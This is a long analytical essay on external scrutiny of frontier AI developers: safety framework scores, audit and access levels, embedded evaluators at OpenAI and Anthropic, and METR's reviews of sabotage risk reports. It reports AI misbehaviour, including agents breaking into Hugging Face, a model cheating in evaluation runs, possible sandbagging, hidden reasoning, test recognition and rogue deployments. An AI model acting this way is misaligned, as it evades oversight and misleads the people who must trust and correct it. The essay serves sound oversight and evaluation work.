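Safety frameworks should be easier to judge, because developers write them to explain what they will do. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and gave a company less credit for writing that it "may consider" a step than for committing to take it.

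Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the frameworks with what AI companies have already written is more telling. A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

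The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best existing provisions would earn 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Developers can copy internal audit arrangements from other industries far more easily than a test for whether an AI model is scheming, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The companies also committed to little outside checking. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to confirm that their security was adequate, and each scored 25%. Anthropic said it planned independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required them for models with "High" capability but gave no detail for the more dangerous "Critical" level. On safeguards against misuse, OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest, also with 25%, and both left outside verification to their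 own discretion. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators. Anthropic has an annual outside review, but it covers only procedural compliance.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they graded documents, a company with strong private practices might score badly and one that ignored its own framework might score well. They also assessed only whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high, or choose incompetent auditors, and still get credit for having thresholds and auditors.

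Anthropic scored 100%, its highest mark, for specifying how often it would test its models, because its policy set both a time limit and a limit based on effective compute. That promise is unusually precise, but effective compute is so hard to measure that an outsider would struggle to check whether a test was due.

Graders can have conflicts of interest too. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

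### What the public indices add

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) in July. For the index, expert reviewers graded nine companies on a wider range of evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. The three that failed were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is 4. It cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

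The grades varied widely by subject. For information sharing, the best company got a B+ and none failed. For existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. Companies are apparently better at publishing information than at showing they could handle the worst dangers, and readers can't see that difference in an overall grade.

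The index can also show changes that a single assessment would miss. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic still came first, so a company can lead the rankings after weakening or dropping one of its most important promises.

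The three assessments reach quite different verdicts on the same companies:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues, to December 2024) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Overall safety (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
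| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI scores lower in the second column than in the first because the two studies applied different standards. Wang and colleagues checked whether it had published evidence of fairly basic steps, while Stelling and colleagues checked whether its framework met the standards of a mature industry. Differences in what is assessed can also change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

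A zero on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is unambiguous because the index measures disclosure itself. According to Wang and colleagues, its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use in society. If a developer publishes nothing about its training data, a zero for transparency is correct whether or not the developer used the data responsibly, which the index does not measure.

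### Failures that outsiders can establish

Outsiders can check a company most reliably when it promises to publish something or changes a document they have already read. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did both. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could see that the card was missing without inside access to the company.

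xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's analysis, which Stelling and colleagues cite. The final framework appeared in August without the thresholds. Outsiders could establish that sequence from public material, but they could not tell from it whether xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them.

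## How much access do outside examiners need, and how much have they been given?

The access an outside examiner needs depends on the claim she is checking. To find out whether xAI dropped its thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them, she would have to read the company's internal messages or talk to the people who made the decision. Checking whether Grok 4 can help someone break into a computer network would mainly require access to the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised outsiders the kind of access an employee has, which would be enough for both kinds of claim. The terms OpenAI agreed to in November are much better suited to claims about models than to claims about the company's decisions.

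### What an auditor could rule out at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's findings. To see how the levels differ, suppose a developer claims that its monitors covered every internal run of its AI agents in March.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer gives her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. She might read the developer's report on coverage and try the monitor on some sample runs. That could rule out a monitor that plainly doesn't work, but she would not notice if the developer had left a run out of its report.

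At AAL-2, the examiner sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. She might choose the runs herself from internal records and interview the engineers who maintain the monitor. It would be hard for the company to hide careless reporting from her, but it could still fool her with falsified records.

An auditor at AAL-3 would assume less and examine the full range of the company's systems, procedures and risks. She might compare the list of runs with records of how the company used its computing power, since a run missing from the list would still have used chips. At AAL-4, she could rule out deception serious enough to matter, so she would also need good reason to believe the computing records.

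Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general, a level the best audits already reach. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon and to run early trials of the two levels above that with auditors.

A single visit, however long, can't establish any of these levels permanently, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated checks on whatever changes fastest.

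### Access to the model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what examiners can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to examine it.

An outside examiner with black-box access can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the examiner inspect everything inside the model and fine-tune it (train it further).

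A model that gives a useless answer to a question about making a toxin may lack the necessary information, be refusing, or be underperforming on purpose. Reading the model's chain of thought can help an examiner tell which, and so can testing a version that wasn't trained to refuse. Without such access, she could report that a dangerous model is safe. She could also report that a safe model is dangerous, and more time to repeat tests and correct faults in them would help her avoid that mistake.

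Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three access levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They believe the levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not explain what the word means in practice.

| Access level | The examiner receives | When it might be suitable | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | Best practice |
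| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | The state of the art |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | More innovative processes |

If they are right, a developer could offer an examiner the lowest of the three levels and truthfully call it "best practice".

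An access level describes what the examiner receives, whereas an assurance level describes how much confidence her conclusions deserve. Extensive access does not guarantee high assurance, because a developer could open every part of one model to her and never mention a more dangerous model that it was using internally. She would have AL3 access to the first model but no basis for an opinion about the company.

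By these standards, examiners have often had little access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through a connection to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. This was extensive access by past standards, but the model access was still black-box on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

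Developers have reasons to limit access. An examiner who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design, and one who studies its safety filters learns how to get past them. Examiners who work with several companies might accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. Supervising examiners also takes employees' time.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and on-site reading rooms. OpenAI has already tried some of them. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted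 them on site, and they used company-issued devices that never left the building. OpenAI would now find it hard to argue that it can't show outsiders its code securely, though it could still argue that doing so for many people over many months would be expensive.

### How many records are enough?

Some of the worst behaviour may also be rare, in which case how much material an examiner can read matters as much as how much she is allowed to see. If a model sabotages a share *p* of its tasks and she reads *n* randomly chosen records of its work, the chance that she sees no sabotage is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*p*.

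Three hundred clean records would therefore be good evidence against sabotage in 1% or more of tasks. She would need about 30,000 for equally good evidence against sabotage in one task in 10,000. If she recognises only half the cases she reads, both numbers double. The calculation also assumes that she draws the sample herself. If the developer chooses the records, it may leave out the ones that show sabotage, so even 30,000 clean records may not be evidence against it.

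After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They could not read 30,000 long records in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. By the investigators' own account, these agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More documents alone would not have helped the investigators much, because they were already short of time to read what they had.

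### Did the examiner test the released version?

The UK AI Security Institute found a flaw in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaw, but the institute could not confirm that the final configuration was secure.

A configuration includes the model and everything the developer puts around it, such as filters on requests, standing instructions and software settings. A fix may be in any of these, so a test of the same model with an older filter is weak evidence about the product customers use. The institute's finding was good evidence that one configuration had a flaw, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the later one.

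OpenAI may well have been right. To confirm it, the institute would have needed the released configuration, a way to check that it was the released one, and time to repeat its attack. It would also have needed to try variations, because a developer can block one form of an attack and leave a similar one open. Charnock and colleagues recommend that examiners keep stable access to a model after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the original test.

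The summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring ended similarly. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI later told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that they had not verified the fixes. If an agreement ends when the examiners hand over their findings, the developer is left to report on its own repairs. Developers could easily avoid this by including a follow-up review in the original terms.

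### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

Embedded evaluators should be able to do better on versions and time, because they work inside the company for weeks or months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September, recommends that developers start hosting them now. It recommends that the assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

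Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced an arrangement with Faculty, owned by the consultancy Accenture, on 18 September and one with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions of the four, as thezvi quotes them, and on the assessors' own terms.

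| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it receives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; pre-approved employees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
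| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. Access to checkpoints matters because a model may develop a bad behavior during training and then learn to hide it, in which case the finished model would show fewer signs of it than the earlier checkpoints.

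Apollo has the most time of any examiner at OpenAI whose terms specify a duration. Six people working full-time for four months would do 24 person-months of work, whereas the three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 working days on site in total.

The hardest of Apollo's four questions about subversion to answer is whether models have attempted it during internal use. A single case would show that they had, but Apollo could rule it out only if it had complete records of internal use and could recognise every attempt in them.

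METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but not beyond it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more than this, a broad survey of misalignment. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, called the arrangement with METR extremely narrow, though he thinks the four collaborations are a reasonable first step.

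Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is right that it differs from the other three jobs, because Goodfire will help improve the models it examines. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's work should not count as an independent check on them.

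### Is this employee-like access?

Altman's pledge did not define "employee-like access". GovAI describes it as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee "studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones notes that METR included the code for training models and the company's simulation tools.

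OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Its list, quoted by ITPro, includes models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. For some technical questions, an assessor's access may therefore come close to METR's standard.

Access to employees is much more restricted. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Her first point is consistent with OpenAI's descriptions, in which the company promises Apollo and Transluce conversations with researchers but lists none for METR.

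Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors about her own manager would therefore have difficulty doing so in confidence. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property ground could cover a great deal, because OpenAI's main assets are its models and training methods.

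Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it on that person's word alone. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can look for records that independently confirm this, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

One reason for this procedure is that the engineer might be mistaken or repeating gossip, and OpenAI should have a chance to correct her. But an attestation comes from the company being examined, so it adds accountability more than independent evidence. OpenAI would find it harder to excuse a false formal statement than a vague remark. If it refused to attest, readers would learn that something was in dispute, but not necessarily what.

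Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. This helps with the completeness problem, since an examiner can't request the records of a system she has never heard of. A casual Slack message between two engineers might also reveal that the system exists. Slack access matters less for testing a checkpoint, and Transluce could find a badly designed alignment test without reading anyone's messages. But an examiner would very probably need those messages to establish whether managers had ignored a warning.

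OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

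The lack of an industry standard explains why the details needed negotiation, but it is a poor explanation for giving less access than Altman had promised, because he had named the standard himself. thezvi points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Under the accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, which is a lower bar than giving examiners the kind of access an employee has.

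Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. The criticism is fair for Apollo's interviews and for Transluce, which sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. It fits METR less well, since METR decides what to look for within the training run it examines. METR's main difficulty is that OpenAI chose that run.

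### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, before it had announced its terms. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of the investigators.

The ostensible reason, according to thezvi, was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. In their own statements, the researchers focus on the access OpenAI was offering. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak has called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

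These accounts do not directly contradict each other, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that his company is retreating from a promise. The timing of Balesni's question does not establish that OpenAI dismissed him for asking it. To settle the matter, an outsider would have to compare what the three shared with what their instructions allowed, which would require OpenAI's internal records.

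Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect the embedded programme. thezvi suggests that they may make other employees more reluctant to talk. Employees on Apollo's approved list now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over what outsiders may know, so they may keep to safe answers even when OpenAI would have allowed them to say more. The company could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

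### What examiners may publish

OpenAI has loosened its terms on publication during 2026. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post first. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, but readers could not tell whether the review had changed anything.

In their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations could not independently disclose where it had done so. Both said they expected more transparency in future.

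Apollo's terms from November are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. It will also list the questions it could not assess.

| Review | What OpenAI could control | What readers could learn about that control |
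|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Approval of the whole post | That OpenAI had approved it |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring (published in October) | Redactions to a broad summary | Not where OpenAI had made redactions |
| Apollo (agreed in November) | Redactions of confidential information | How redactions affected the conclusions |

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could still describe an embarrassing detail as confidential, and the two would then have to argue about OpenAI's motive. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion article, proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to keep from the public. The published version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and whether there was a serious disagreement. This would be better because neither party would decide its own case. OpenAI's protocols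 have a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but a dispute process protects readers only if the person deciding is independent of the company.

Developers can also affect when the public learns of a finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw. It is harder to defend for a finding about missing records or a skipped review, which attackers can't exploit. An agreement could distinguish between these two kinds of finding and set a date after which the assessor may publish either.

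Anthropic has given up more control over publication than OpenAI, since METR does not need its prior approval and accepts only limited redactions.

### Who pays the examiners, and who chooses them?

An examiner with full access may still soften a finding to please a client. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want developers to offer standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient firm. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

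Faculty's position at Anthropic shows how hard it is to decide whether an evaluator is independent. Faculty's owner, Accenture, is also a commercial partner of Anthropic. Anthropic requires its evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing the partnership. But Accenture still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company that Faculty examines, so readers should know about the partnership when they weigh Faculty's findings.

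METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a company that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back. METR also has personal connections to developers, as its founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. The field is so small that a rule excluding everyone with such a past would also exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods instead of a ban.

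According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an examiner that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

In all of these arrangements, the developer chose its examiner. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. METR isn't a vendor, since it doesn't charge, but developers still select it. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would provide accreditation and funding. If such a body also assigned the examiners, a developer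 could no longer reward a lenient examiner with more work. The developer could still decide what the examiner saw, unless the clearinghouse or a regulator could require access.

### Who checks whether a developer keeps its commitments?

thezvi argues that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers what he considers an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The announced scopes support him. Apollo and METR will study how models behave, Transluce will judge the quality of tests, and Goodfire will look inside the models.

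Suppose OpenAI had a rule requiring a committee to approve the test results before each release. Transluce might find that the tests were excellent without learning that the committee had never met. Apollo might find no subversion in a model that OpenAI had released against its own rule. Both reports could be accurate without revealing that OpenAI had broken the rule.

Transluce's planned follow-on assessment comes closest to this sort of checking. So far, OpenAI and Transluce only intend to carry it out, over about eight weeks in early 2027, and to include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. If Transluce can see the records of a decision as well as a description of the process, it could compare what happened with what OpenAI's framework required.

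GovAI's three recommended areas also concentrate on the controls and the models. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that judge a company against its own stated policies as well as regulations and industry best practice. For that, an auditor needs meeting minutes, sign-offs, earlier policy drafts and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

The annual procedural review under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an outside check on whether staff followed the company's procedures, and is separate from the embedded evaluations. An embedded evaluator might also be able to study whether the procedures work, because she could follow a single test from the rule that required it, through the results, to the decision based on them.

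## What happened when outsiders reviewed developers' own risk assessments?

METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but found the evidence weaker with each review. In the third, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only source of information.

### The pilot review of 2025

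In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as poisoning its successors' training data, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who defends rough early commitments, is one of the report's four authors.

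Their argument rested on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

A small team spent about ten weeks on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The team read the unredacted report, a draft review by another group inside Anthropic, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm each item on a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on.

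One item on the checklist was whether Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating. This matters because developers look for bad intentions partly by reading a model's chain of thought, and a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave such thoughts out while still acting on them.

Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR learned of the mistake from Anthropic rather than by examining Anthropic's records. Questions like this can lead an honest developer to correct its mistakes even when the reviewer has modest access, but a dishonest developer could have given the same first answer and stood by it.

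METR tried to guard against that by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This was a good design, since employees can't easily repeat an official answer they don't know. But METR had done only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is some reassurance, though one person is unlikely to know about everything on the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

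METR's main disagreement was about simpler kinds of deception. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or leaving a bad motive out of the chain of thought, may not be complex, because training could make either something like an instinct. Anthropic's case relied heavily on its alignment tests, and a model that recognised those tests without saying so might behave well only while taking them. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

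An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. Anthropic's redactions were small, it marked each one in the public text, and METR considered them justified. But METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers can't see them.

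### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from use

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but disputes much of the support for it. The reviewers had seen the five passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of their questions.

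One of METR's two major objections was to the alignment tests, many of which used artificial scenarios that METR expected the model could recognise. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring the models' capabilities, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warned that it had not checked both models in the same way. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain".

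The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, and METR's next review focused on that survey.

METR dropped several of its smaller objections after private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic's private explanation satisfied METR, but readers aren't told what it was.

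Anthropic's correspondence with METR did not always strengthen its case. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, used a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in Anthropic's other experiments. That response seems right, since a developer that finds one faulty experiment has probably not found them all.

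Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. METR wanted these stated, ideally in a form that a test could refute. The review therefore made an important part of Anthropic's argument easier to check. When METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, it expected Anthropic to update the public report in the same way.

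METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Later that month, METR published the results of a separate exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's description of its monitors would have struggled to find any of these vulnerabilities.

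### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's third review examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research and development. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on answers from 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

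Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. METR's two reviews of 2026 show how it arrived at that result:

| Stage | Already possible or likely | Unlikely (under 50%) | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| After Anthropic contacted the five | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

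One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR's March review repeated Anthropic's mistake of saying that all five had changed their answers, because METR had no other source. It learned of the error only when Anthropic shared more detail, and even then it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The survey would have been weak evidence even with all 16 answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low", would have produced the same result as 16 who each put it at 1%. Employees also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a danger level, which may have nudged them towards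 reassuring answers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by May the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's agreement is good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons when it released the model, before those months of public use. If a model really were dangerous, evidence from public use would come only after it had caused harm.

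By then, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, and prepared an updated review on that assumption. It also recommended larger and more neutral surveys, and more direct measures of progress, such as how quickly the company's algorithms were becoming more efficient. It objected to the overall argument because Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

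### Four companies and the right to leave quietly

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the month ending 16 March 2026, instead of reviewing a company's argument. This avoids a weakness of reviewing risk reports, where the developer decides what the argument is about.

METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' best internal models. Each company also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

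METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

METR didn't need the companies' approval for the public report, but it sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. It had less freedom in its reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, because Anthropic could veto the reviews entirely. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR had to rephrase only one minor point in the March review.

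The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had a different protection. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not publicly disclose the company's participation.

Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this one, five of them have serious safety problems, and three of those five leave after reading their private reports. Readers then see serious problems at two of seven companies and conclude that the problems affect 29% of the industry, when they affect half of it. Even if all seven findings were accurate, readers would reach the wrong conclusion because they didn't know that three companies were missing.

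If the departures were public, readers could draw conclusions from them. One company might leave because it was short of staff, but three leaving soon after the private reports arrived would look bad. When companies leave silently, readers can't distinguish them from companies that refused to join or that METR never invited. Anthropic's veto in its own reviews was less of a problem in this respect, because METR could say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why.

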